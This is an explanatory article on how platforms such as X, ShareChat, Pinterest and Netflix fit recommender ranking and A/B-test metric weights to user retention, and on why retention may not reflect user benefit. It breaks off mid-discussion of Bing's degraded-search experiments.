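# Fitting metric weights to user retention, and why retention is not the same as benefit

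## Short-term metrics, weights and the long-term target

Social networks, video services and online shops use recommender systems to choose and order the items each person sees. Such a system typically predicts several things a person might do soon after seeing an item, such as clicking on it, replying to it or watching it to the end. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results into one score. The company has to choose these weights, and so decide, for example, how many clicks a reply is worth. Many companies choose the weights that best predict retention, meaning whether users come back, or that increase it in experiments. Their engineers often also treat retention as a sign that the product benefited users. This is disputed, because people also come back out of habit, against their own better judgement, or because they would lose too much by leaving.

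### From predictions to an order

The first recommender systems asked people outright. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, which filtered posts on the discussion network Usenet, collected single-keystroke ratings and predicted which posts a reader would rate highly. Getting people to rate everything they read proved difficult, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop on recommender systems, and designers turned to behaviour that users produce anyway: clicks, purchases, later comments and watch time. A behaviour of this kind, measurable within days, is a short-term metric, or signal. The usual way to combine several of them is a weighted sum:

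score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the model's estimate of the probability that this person will perform behaviour k on this item, and wₖ is the weight of that behaviour. For minutes watched, pₖ is the expected number of minutes instead of a probability. The system scores every candidate item and sorts them from highest to lowest.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open about its weights. Its documentation describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the company released the weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, and −234 for reporting it.

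Suppose two posts compete for the top of a user's feed: a photo of a friend's puppy and a complaint about parking on the user's street. The probabilities below are invented. Likes keep X's August weight of 0.5, and only the weight on replies changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.100 + 0.050 = 0.150 | 0.100 + 0.020 = 0.120 |
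| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.025 + 0.150 = 0.175 | 0.025 + 0.060 = 0.085 |

The predictions about this reader are the same in both columns, but the parking complaint comes first with X's weight of 5 and the puppy comes first with a weight of 2. The order flips at a weight of 3.75.

When X released its code, some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and the developers had to add an explanation. According to Antipov, the weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received, and that probability is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. Rare behaviours need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a report were exactly a thousand times less likely than a like, it would shift the average score by less than half as much as the like does, even with a weight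 468 times as large.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, since doubling every weight leaves the order unchanged. Those ratios change over time. According to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a reply was worth 27 retweets in the formula Twitter released in 2023. In X's August 2026 figures, it is worth five. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* notes that platforms adjust such weights frequently, and X's August values are probably already out of date. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a weak source because it is one user's reading of later releases, puts the weight on "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. But it also puts the weight on a like at 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79.

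The weighted sum is the core of a ranking algorithm, but platforms usually adjust the scores it produces. X, for example, lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and of repeated posts by one author. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper from an earlier workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments.

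### Ranking weights and test weights

Companies also use weights outside the ranking formula. Before a company changes its feed for everyone, it normally runs an A/B test: it assigns users at random to the old version or the new one and compares what they do. Say the new version brings 2% more clicks and 1% fewer comments. To decide whether that is an improvement, the company needs a composite metric. The trade name is overall evaluation criterion, and in its simplest form it is another weighted sum:

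change in composite metric = Σ vₖ × (change in metric k)

If clicks and comments both have a weight of 1, the new version gains a point and the company launches it. If comments have a weight of 3 instead, it loses a point and the company drops it.

Each time someone opens the feed, the ranking weights (w) multiply predictions about one person and one item. The test weights (v) multiply measured differences between two groups of users, once per experiment. When a team proposes a new ranking formula, for instance one that raises the reply weight from 2 to 5, an A/B test compares it with the current formula, and the test weights determine which one the team keeps.

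The common claim that a platform "maximises engagement" is ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric: the ranking function; the metrics that decide a launch after a test of one or two weeks; team goals over six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who never received the new features; and topline goals for a team or the whole company, such as revenue. A feed can rank posts by predicted clicks even if the company's leaders would be willing to give up clicks for something else.

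### Why the target lies beyond the test

A company cannot work out how to weight its short-term metrics from those metrics alone. They come in different units and sometimes move in opposite directions, and any one of them can mislead, as clicks do when a clickbait headline attracts readers but gives them nothing. The company needs a later outcome to which clicks and comments both contribute, so that it can weight each by its contribution. Many organisations call this outcome their north star metric. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and moved to a combination of clicks and watch time. By its own account, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, clicks fell in the short term, which would have led someone judging the change by clicks to reverse it, but retention rose in the long term.

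*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) explains why companies don't run every test until the long-term outcome is known. The paper came out of a daylong workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities discussed and revised propositions about industry practice. The participants agreed unanimously that platforms prioritize outcomes they monitor quarterly or yearly, and that running experiments long enough to observe those outcomes would be infeasible. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year, so waiting six months for each would leave thousands of decisions pending at any time.

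Effects on retention are especially slow to appear. Participants reported that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. On subscription services where customers renew every 30 days, roughly half won't have faced a renewal decision by the end of a two-week test.

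In the paper's standard problem, a company changes its ranking algorithm and wants to predict the effect on daily active users six months later from seven days of A/B test data on engagement (clicks, likes, comments, shares, return visits). Each seven-day measure that helps with the forecast is a proxy metric. A surrogate index is a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from one or more proxy metrics, and its coefficients are an obvious source of weights. Companies estimate these coefficients from past experiments or from ordinary usage records. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the long-term metric itself, where the company uses the effect on daily active users in the first week as a guide to the effect after six months. Participants said that more elaborate formulas often predict no better.

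Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run but hurt in the long run. The best supporting figure comes from Netflix, whose researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Two months is not very long, though, and Sigerson and colleagues themselves call systematic public evidence scarce, partly because companies reserve long experiments for their most significant changes. The known exceptions mostly involve content quality. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, mainly terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active.

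A proxy can also fail because a team starts optimizing for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that activity at day 7 correlated with activity at day 60 across past experiments. The company then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity at day 7, but the old correlation with activity at day 60 no longer holds.

### What companies count as retention

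Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a user-level metric of "the active choice to use the platform", in contrast to engagement, which is an action on a particular item. Several measures fit the definition:

- Next-day return is the share of one day's users who come back the day after.
- Sessions per user is the number of separate visits a person makes over a stated period, say a week.
- Daily active users (DAU) is the number of people who use the product on a given day. Monthly active users (MAU) is the same count over a month.
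- Subscription renewal is the share of subscribers who pay again when their term ends.

Daily active users (DAU) and retention can differ. A service that 100 people open every day and a service that 700 people open once a week both have about 100 DAU, but nearly everyone returns the next day to the first and almost no one does to the second. Company-wide DAU also rises when new people sign up, even if retention doesn't change. This matters less in an A/B test. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so a difference in DAU between them reflects how often the people in each group came back.

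Some writers use "retention" even more broadly, to include how long people spend in the app. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper about recommendations on the image-collecting site Pinterest, lists 0.41% more sessions longer than five minutes and 0.39% more time in the app as retention gains, alongside a 0.1% rise in active users. Total time in the app depends on how long people stay once they have opened it, so it can double without any more people opening the app. Elon Musk, X's owner, recently publicised a similar total, "daily user active seconds", according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

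"Long-term" also has no fixed length. Next-day return is known within two days, sooner than most tests end. The notification example uses day 60 as its north star, and the standard problem uses a target six months ahead. A claim that a set of weights "improves long-term retention" means little until the reader knows the period.

### Why company leaders watch daily active users

Leaders of large platforms care more about long-run retention than about any single kind of engagement, and they usually measure it with DAU. The most obvious reason is financial, since advertising businesses can only show ads to people who visit, and subscription businesses depend on renewals. Investors also watch the number of active users, some version of which is the only non-financial figure that most publicly traded platforms report in their quarterly results. On social products, each person who is present and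 posting also makes the product more worth visiting for everyone else.

Outsiders often miss this preference because the company's teams chase clicks and comments. They do so mainly because those metrics respond within the length of a test. Most ranking changes also move engagement and retention in the same direction, so the company seldom has to reveal which it would sacrifice. Experiments support the link between the two. Several platforms reported at the 2024 workshop that users kept on a roughly chronological feed for months or years spent much less time on the platform and came back less than users whose feed ranked posts largely by predicted engagement.

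All of these reasons would hold for a company that was indifferent to its users' welfare. They explain why a business would sensibly want high DAU, but it would take a separate argument to show that people are better off for coming back.

### Different reasons for the same return

Benefit here means how much using a product improves a person's life, by their own considered judgement or by a measure of wellbeing. For example, someone benefits when a video on bleeding a radiator helps them warm their flat that evening. Engagement can diverge from benefit. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users in which the algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

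People use a product out of habit when cues and past repetition lead them to open it without making a fresh decision. A man who opens a weather app whenever he puts the kettle on probably benefits from the habit, but other habits do nothing for the people who have them.

Compulsion is use beyond what a person wants on reflection. For example, a student means to stop at eleven, scrolls until one, regrets it in the morning and does the same the next night. Clinical addiction is the severe and much rarer case.

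Lock-in means people stay with a product because leaving is hard, not because the product is better. A parent who dislikes a messaging app keeps it because their child's class arranges everything there. People may also stay to avoid losing their contacts, stored photographs or purchase histories.

The man with the kettle, the student and the parent each add one to the DAU count, just as the person with the radiator does. Suppose a company finds that saving a recipe and watching an autoplayed video after midnight are each associated with 0.3 extra days of use in the following month. People who save recipes come back to cook from them, while people who watch after midnight come back in the way the student does. A fit to retention gives both behaviours the same weight, so the feed promotes them equally. The meaning of that weight depends on why people returned, which the retention data do not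 record.

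## How weights are learned from retention data

The most direct way to fit ranking weights to retention is to try many combinations and keep the one whose score correlates best with retention. ShareChat, an Indian company with two short-video apps that each have more than 160 million monthly users, used to start this way when weighting the nine behaviours its model predicts for each video, which include liking it, sharing it and ending the session. Its engineers then adjusted the weights by hand over several rounds and ran A/B tests to decide which version to keep. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) describe this procedure and the automated one they built to improve on it in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*.

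A/B tests are a necessary check because correlations in usage records can be misleading. Suppose people with long commutes share more videos and also open the app more often. Sharing correlates with retention and gets a large weight, even if showing people more shareable videos brings nobody back. A test would expose the mistake, but each test compares only a few sets of weights, and nine weights with just five possible values each make almost two million sets.

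### Randomising the weights

ShareChat randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks and logged their behaviour to learn how the weights affected it. Randomisation made commuters about as common among users with a high share weight as among those with a low one. If users with a high share weight came back more, the weight was the likely cause.

Jeunen and colleagues advise drawing the weights from a bell curve centred on their current values rather than uniformly from a range. With eight weights, a uniform draw has about a one-in-six chance of keeping all of them within the middle 80% of their ranges. Most of the data would therefore come from combinations with at least one weight near the end of its range, which the company is unlikely to adopt.

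Almost no two users receive exactly the same weights, so the engineers can't simply average the results of everyone who had a particular set. They estimate its value from users whose weights were similar, using a technique called importance weighting:

V(θ) = Σᵢ ρᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = π_θ(aᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ)

- aᵢ is the set of ranking weights that user i received.
- rᵢ is the reward, meaning the outcome the company wants to raise, such as the number of days on which user i came back.
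- θ is the candidate set of weights that the engineers are evaluating.
- π_θ(aᵢ) is the height, at aᵢ, of a bell curve centred on θ. It is large when user i's weights were close to the candidate.
- π₀(aᵢ) is the probability density with which the experiment drew aᵢ. Dividing by it stops common draws from dominating the estimate just because they were common.
- ρᵢ is how much user i counts, and V(θ) is the estimated average reward if everyone had the weights θ.

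In an invented example with a single weight, on sharing, three users drew weights of 3, 5 and 7, all equally likely, and came back on 10, 14 and 9 of the following 21 days. To evaluate a weight of 5 with a bell curve of standard deviation 1, the engineers count the user who drew 5 in full and the other two at 0.135 each. The estimate is (0.135 × 10 + 14 + 0.135 × 9) / 1.27, or about 13.0 days. The same calculation for a weight of 3 gives 10.5 days.

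Nobody should choose a weight of 5 on this evidence, since nearly all of it comes from one person. A wider bell curve would bring in more users, but their weights would be less like the candidate, and the estimate would drift towards the average for the whole experiment. There is also a danger in searching over many candidates, because the search tends to pick those that happened to have unusually active users nearby. Jeunen and colleagues therefore choose the weights with the best pessimistic estimate, the lower end of a confidence interval:

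θ* = the θ that maximises V(θ) − z√(s²(θ)/Ñ)

Here s²(θ) is the estimated variance, z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and Ñ is a corrected sample size. A candidate with a slightly lower estimate can rank first if more evidence supports it.

The sample size correction is for cases like the three users, where the usual formula makes the interval too narrow. The engineers first calculate an effective sample size, E. In their best-performing version, E is 1 divided by the largest share of the weighted total that any one user contributes. The middle user in the example contributes about 85%, so E is about 1.2. The corrected sample size is Ñ = 1 + N(E − 1)/E, where N is the actual number of users. This turns 3 into about 1.5, but leaves N almost unchanged when no user contributes a large share. In simulations, the correction reduced the sample needed for a reliable 95% interval by a factor of about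 60 on average.

The method failed when the reward was retention itself, even with 4.5 million users. The intervals for "retained users" were so wide that they included a 300% gain, which the paper notes no change to the recommendations could produce. ShareChat got usable estimates only after replacing retention with a more sensitive reward.

### A more sensitive substitute for retention

Changing the ranking formula moves retention very little compared with its natural variation. Whether someone opens a video app tomorrow depends much more on how their day goes than on which formula ranked today's videos. Suppose a new formula raises the share of users who return the next day from 50% to 50.05%. By the standard calculation, an A/B test that measures each person once needs nearly 16 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

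ShareChat's substitute is a composite metric with test weights learned from past experiments. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) used 153 A/B tests from 2023. In 58 of them, the company was confident which version was better, usually because the north star or an important guardrail metric (one that a change must not worsen) had improved significantly and later checks confirmed the result. The remaining tests were inconclusive, but the engineers included only those where they were convinced something had changed.

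For each test, the method calculates how clearly a composite metric separates the two versions:

z(v) = v·d / √(v·C·v)

The vector v contains the test weights, d contains the measured difference between the versions on each metric, and C is the covariance matrix of those differences, which describes how noisy they are and how correlated their errors are. The numerator is the change in the composite metric, and the denominator is its standard error. A large positive z means that the composite metric is clearly higher for the better version. Weights that double z let the company reach the same level of significance with a quarter as many users.

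Jeunen and Ustimenko show that choosing v to maximise the average z over past tests, as earlier researchers did for a search engine, can favour a metric that is sometimes clearly wrong. A metric that scores 1.97 in two tests favours the better version both times, at the usual 5% threshold. A metric that scores 8.00 in one test and −2.58 in the other has a higher average, 2.71, but significantly favours the worse version in the second test. They instead minimise the average p-value, 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The p-value is close to 0 when a metric clearly favours the better version and close to 1 when it clearly favours the worse one. The first metric now averages 0.02 and the second 0.50, and raising a z of 8 to 10 barely changes the p-value. A logarithmic variant penalises wrong answers even more.

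On tests held out of the training, the metrics learned from average z sometimes significantly contradicted the north star, while those learned from p-values did not. At the 5% level, the learned metric had 67% more statistical power than the north star, meaning it was that much more likely to detect a real difference. By itself, however, it did not significantly beat the best single short-term metric. It was more useful alongside the other metrics. When the company declared a result if the north star, the best proxy or the learned metric was significant, with a correction for testing several metrics, it gained 25–30% in power over using the north star and proxies alone.

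Small datasets also limit how complex the formula can be. ShareChat had about 100 metrics but used only 10, because 153 tests are too few to estimate 100 weights reliably. It found that the number of days on which a person plays at least a certain number of videos is a better metric than total video plays, which reflect a few very heavy users. It also found that ratios such as likes per play are often misleading. If plays rise by 3% and likes by 2%, the ratio falls, even though the company would welcome both increases.

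A company can run the same check on metrics it already uses. ShareChat examined daily active users, users with at least one positive engagement, and time spent, and found that none of the three had significantly contradicted the north star in its past experiments. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) reports that using the three together reduced missed effects by 35% compared with using daily active users alone.

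### What happened when ShareChat deployed the weights

Using the learned metric as the reward, ShareChat found from the randomised data a set of ranking weights that was significantly better than the weights in the experiment. It then compared weights learned this way with its existing, hand-tuned weights in two 14-day A/B tests on different apps. The first test had 6.4 million users and used one set of weights for the whole app, while the second had 10 million users and used separate weights for each feed. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the relative change, corrected for testing several metrics.

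| Metric | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time in the app | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

ShareChat's method significantly raised its target, the learned reward, on both platforms. The effect on retention is less clear. Platform A's interval includes zero and rules out more than a very small gain. Platform B's interval lies just above zero, and the difference between the two results could come from the separate weights, the app or chance. The tests measured next-day return over two weeks, so they can't show whether the new weights kept more people on the app six months later.

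These are respectable results, since the old weights already came from a search for correlation with retention and several rounds of tuning. Jeunen and colleagues also call the gains on platform B "an important improvement to end-users' experience", because retention and time spent are hard to move. But how hard a metric is to move is no evidence of whether users benefit when it moves. Every outcome in the table is either a measure of use or a composite that ShareChat built to track its north star metric. The paper reports no measure of satisfaction, regret or wellbeing.

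### Regression across past experiments

A company with many completed experiments can also estimate how short-term effects translate into long-term ones. It treats each experiment as one data point and fits an equation such as:

effect on retention = β₁ × (effect on clicks) + β₂ × (effect on comments) + error

The coefficients β₁ and β₂ can be used as test weights. If changes that added 1% to comments typically added 0.2% to retention, while changes that added 1% to clicks added 0.05%, a 1% increase in comments gets four times the weight of a 1% increase in clicks. This method compares the results of product changes instead of correlating behavior across users, so it shouldn't matter that commuters both share more and return more.

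Differences between users still distort the results through measurement error, because random assignment makes two groups equal only on average. If the group with the new version happens to get slightly more enthusiasts, it shows more clicks and more retention even if the new version did nothing. If it gets slightly fewer, both numbers fall. In a plot of retention against clicks for a hundred such experiments, the points slope upward even though none of the changes had any effect.

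With one proxy, the slope from an ordinary regression tends towards:

naive slope = [Cov(P, Y) + Cov(e_P, e_Y)] / [Var(P) + Var(e_P)]

P and Y are the true effects on the proxy and the north star, and e_P and e_Y are the errors in measuring them. The company wants the slope Cov(P, Y)/Var(P). The extra term in the numerator comes from correlated errors, and the extra term in the denominator comes from noise in the proxy. If the two errors were independent, the noise would only pull the slope towards zero, but they are usually correlated because both come from the same users.

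The naive slope is a weighted average of the slope across product changes and the slope across individual users. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) uses simulation settings in which these two slopes differ widely. An extra unit of the proxy goes with 0.08 more units of the north star when a product change causes it, but with 0.32 more when it reflects differences between users. If noise made up half of the variance in the measured proxy effects, the regression would give 0.20, two and a half times the correct value of 0.08. Running more experiments of the same size would narrow the uncertainty around 0.20 but would not correct the error.

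One remedy is experiment splitting. The analyst divides the users in each experiment at random into two halves, and compares the proxy effect in the first half with the north star effect in the second. The enthusiasts who happened to land in the new version's group in one half have no influence on the other, so the errors no longer move together. Noise in the denominator can be removed in the same way:

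corrected slope = Cov(P̂₁, Ŷ₂) / Cov(P̂₁, P̂₂)

The hats mark measured effects, and the subscripts mark which half each effect comes from. Chou uses a cross-fold estimator of this kind, citing Coey and Cunningham (2019) and Bibaut and colleagues (2024).

The other remedy is to subtract the covariance of the errors from the covariance of the measured effects, which leaves an estimate of the covariance of the true effects. This works because the measured covariance is the sum of the other two, and a company can estimate the error covariance well from its data on millions of individual users. For this step, Chou recommends the nonparametric estimators in Bibaut and colleagues' *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, or Bayesian methods that shrink noisy estimates.

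How much the correction matters depends on how noisy the proxy's measured effects are. Chou applied splitting to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment groups, using what he calls clicks as the proxy and what he calls plays, rather than retention, as the north star. The corrected and uncorrected lines nearly coincided. The effects on clicks varied by about twelve times their standard error, so noise made up less than 1% of their variance. For plays the ratio was only two, so noise would have made up about a quarter of the variance if plays had been the proxy.

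### How far to trust the proxy

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) plotted 70 metrics from more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. They found that the more sensitive a metric was, meaning the more often it gave a significant result, the less the effects on it correlated with long-term effects on the north star. The short-term value of the north star had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity. The paper's method finds the weighted sums of metrics whose sensitivity can't be increased without reducing their correlation with the north star, and the company chooses among them.

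Chou's answer is to let the size of the experiment decide. He judges each test by a blend, a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on north star), and chooses a so that launching the winners brings the largest expected gain in the north star. For large enough tests, a good approximation to the best weights is:

weights ∝ [Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n]⁻¹ Γ

Σ is the covariance of the true effects, Ω is the covariance of the metrics across individual users, and n is the number of users in each group. Γ contains the covariance of each metric's true effect with that of the north star, and z is the threshold for significance. In a small test, the term with Ω is large, so metrics with little noise get more weight. As n grows, that term shrinks towards zero and all the weight moves to the north star.

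In the Netflix tests, the formula gave clicks all the weight when there were fewer than about 2 million users per group. At the typical size of 5 million, clicks got 52% and plays 48%, and at 25 million, plays got about 90%. In Chou's simulations of changes that had no effect on the north star, relying on a proxy alone led to mistaken launches more often as tests grew, unless the proxy's true effects matched the north star's perfectly. A larger test measures the effect on clicks more precisely, but that doesn't help if the change increases only clicks.

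### Fitting to usage records

Regression across experiments requires many experiments that ran long enough to measure the outcome, and Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have them. The usual alternative is to fit a surrogate index to ordinary usage records. A company might take everyone who used its app in the first week of January, record what they did that week, and fit a formula that predicts how many days they used it in July. In a new A/B test, the company applies the formula to each person's first week and compares the two groups' average predictions.

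That comparison gives the right answer only if three things are true. First, nothing unmeasured can influence both the January behaviour and the July outcome. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop pointed out that free time influences both, since people with more of it are more active now and more likely to be active later. Second, the product change must affect the July outcome only through the behaviours in the formula. A burst of notifications might raise clicks this week but also lead people to mute the app, and a formula containing only clicks would miss the muting. Third, the relationship in the old records must hold for the users and changes in the new test.

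Many participants doubted these assumptions for their own platforms. A 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora supports their doubts. Researchers compared its results with estimates from several observational methods, including some with detailed controls for differences between users, and found that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The participants generally preferred weights learned from experiments.

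A biased index can still lead to good decisions. If it doubles every effect, it gives the wrong forecast for July but picks the same winners. Workshop participants from two organisations said that their observational indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome. But workshop participants also heard that companies have so few long experiments to compare against that these checks often can't detect a failure.

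Netflix's review of 200 tests used an early measurement of the outcome instead of an elaborate index, and launch decisions at two weeks agreed with those at two months 95% of the time. Sigerson and colleagues note that this limits what more complex formulas can add. Judged by agreement with the two-month decisions, even a perfect formula could have changed only about ten of the 200 decisions.

Agreement can be high even when a company misses many good changes, though, because it also counts the tests that the company rejects at both dates. Suppose 20 of 200 changes deserve a launch at two months, and the company uses two-week data to launch only ten of them, correctly rejecting the other 180 changes. The decisions agree in 95% of tests, but the company has missed half of its good changes. The figure is also weak evidence about the kinds of change whose effects are known to reverse sign, such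 as some changes to content quality.

### The methods in use in 2026

Pinterest combines observational screening with A/B tests. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that come before a lasting rise in use. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, recorded what those users did on a given day, and checked whether they were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of them were. Given one user who became more active and one who didn't, a model trained on these records correctly ranked the first as more likely to do so about 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

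The researchers also found that a behaviour's apparent value can depend on how they measure it. Clicks on pictures and brief contact with many kinds of content seemed to predict greater use later, but the relationship turned negative after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen and for that person's usual behaviour. Saving pictures and following a chain of related ones still predicted greater use. A formula fitted to raw counts could therefore have rewarded shallow browsing.

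Wang and colleagues also report that people return sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, by a median of about 2.2 hours. They acknowledge that this finding is observational. Someone redecorating a kitchen will probably have long sessions and come back soon whatever Pinterest recommends.

Pinterest then adds predictions of the promising behaviours to its ranking score. It uses an automated search to choose the weights, looking for settings that improve metrics related to retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. One new term has a negative weight and lowers the score of pictures that people are likely to enlarge and leave almost at once. At first, the cutoff for leaving was one second for everyone. The overall numbers improved, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less regular users. Pinterest reduced the cutoff for those users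 to half a second, and in a month-long test the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both regular and less regular users. Another new term, which rewards recommendations that lead to further saves and downloads, raised weekly active users by about 0.1%. Pinterest now uses such terms in its home feed, related pictures, search and notifications.

Netflix applies the weights earlier, during training. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system built on a large language model, which reads a text summary of a member's viewing history and scores the titles in the catalogue. The system learns from examples of what members watched. Separate reward models, fitted to historical data, give each example a weight, and training multiplies the error on the example by that weight. Viewing that tends to bring members back to Netflix, or to lead them to explore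 more of the catalogue, gets a larger weight. If one example has a weight of 2 and another 0.5, the same size of error counts four times as much on the first, so the model learns to get that kind of title right. Other rewards balance films against games and live events for business reasons.

Netflix tested GenRec on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks and reports a statistically significant gain of 0.006% on an unnamed core metric. The test compared the whole new system with the old one, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the retention-based weights. Li and colleagues describe their goal as long-term member satisfaction and treat engagement that brings members back as evidence of it.

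### No method tests retention itself

Zito and colleagues come closest to stating the missing step. They write that a metric would ideally rise when users' experience improves over the long term and fall when it deteriorates, but reliable data on this are hard to get, so they compare each metric with the long-term north star instead. The north star is a practical substitute because every experiment produces a value for it, while very few produce a good measure of how users' lives went.

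ShareChat's randomised weights, the learned metrics and the regressions across experiments all use retention or another north-star metric as a proxy for user benefit. Their designers check, in some cases carefully, whether short-term metrics predict the north star, but none of them checks whether people who return more are better off. A better estimator or a larger experiment would not fix this.

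The choice of input metrics can remove evidence that retention and benefit differ. Jeunen and Ustimenko call it a "capital sin" for a metric to show a significant result in the opposite direction to the north star, and they selected input metrics that rarely do this. Suppose ShareChat had also asked users whether they were glad of the time they spent, and the answers got worse in experiments where retention improved. By this standard, the survey would be an unreliable metric, and the engineers would leave it out.

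## Why retention is defended as a measure of benefit

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If someone always buys rye bread when white bread costs the same, they presumably prefer rye. Engineers who treat retention as evidence of benefit make a similar inference about apps, based on whether users return rather than what they click.

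A click is a poor guide to benefit because people click before they know what they will get. If someone taps on "Dentists hate this trick" and finds three paragraphs about brushing, the click still counts. Other kinds of engagement can mislead too. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2018 post by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who wrote that people engage more with content the closer it gets to breaking the site's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

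People decide whether to return to a product after they have used it. By the hundredth visit, they know what the feed is usually like, and they could be doing something else. If the headlines keep disappointing them, they will open the app less often or stop. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) write in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, that "satisfied users will come more". Netflix's engineers similarly treat engagement that brings members back as evidence of satisfaction, and OpenAI makes the same argument about people who return to ChatGPT.

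The argument also appeals to people who don't want platforms to judge their users' tastes. If a company ranks videos by how good they are for people, it has to decide whether an hour of chess is better than an hour of celebrity gossip. Ranking by retention lets it leave that decision to its users, who know more about their own lives than its engineers do.

### What the argument requires of users

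Returning is evidence of benefit only if users learn from experience. They learn easily when the disappointment is quick and obvious, as with the dentists' trick, but less easily when they don't discover the problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a BuzzFeed analysis which found that half of the Facebook posts with the most engagement about the 2016 US election were misinformation. Readers who believed those posts had no reason to feel let down and may have kept returning.

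For retention to indicate benefit, users must also be free to leave. A parent who needs a messaging app for their child's class can't easily quit it. Even people without such ties need a better alternative. If every video app is full of the same clickbait, returning to one of them shows only that it is no worse than the rest.

Finally, the defense depends on users acting on their considered wishes. A student who keeps scrolling past bedtime knows what the app is like and could delete it. Opening it again the next night shows what they want at that moment, which may not be what they want in the morning.

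The argument for retention requires only that enough users meet these conditions often enough for better products to keep more users. Companies have tested parts of this claim, usually by making a product better or worse and recording how much people used it afterwards.

### Bing's broken search results

In one experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor search results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because their first search had failed, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked more relevant than the results. Bing's executives had set share of all searches and revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug appeared to be a large improvement by those measures.

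The team worked out what had gone wrong by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so the total number of queries can differ between the two versions only through queries per session and sessions per user. Queries per session should usually fall when search improves, because someone who finds the bus timetable at the first attempt doesn't need a second. But this number also falls when people give up. Sessions per user should rise when search improves, since satisfied people have more reason to use Bing for their next question.

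Suppose someone has 20 sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 40 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 44. If the person later loses patience and cuts back to 17 sessions, the total drops to about 37, but a one-week test would end before that happened. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of the criterion for judging Bing's experiments. They would have liked to count completed tasks instead, but had no good way to identify them.

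The team assumed that satisfied users come back more. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) tested this by making search results worse on purpose. The experiment had 2.2 million users in the United States and ran for 47 days in early 2011. About half got an older, less accurate ranking algorithm. When they searched for "yahoo email", for example, they saw Yahoo's homepage, a how-to article and a Wikipedia page before anything that looked like the email service.

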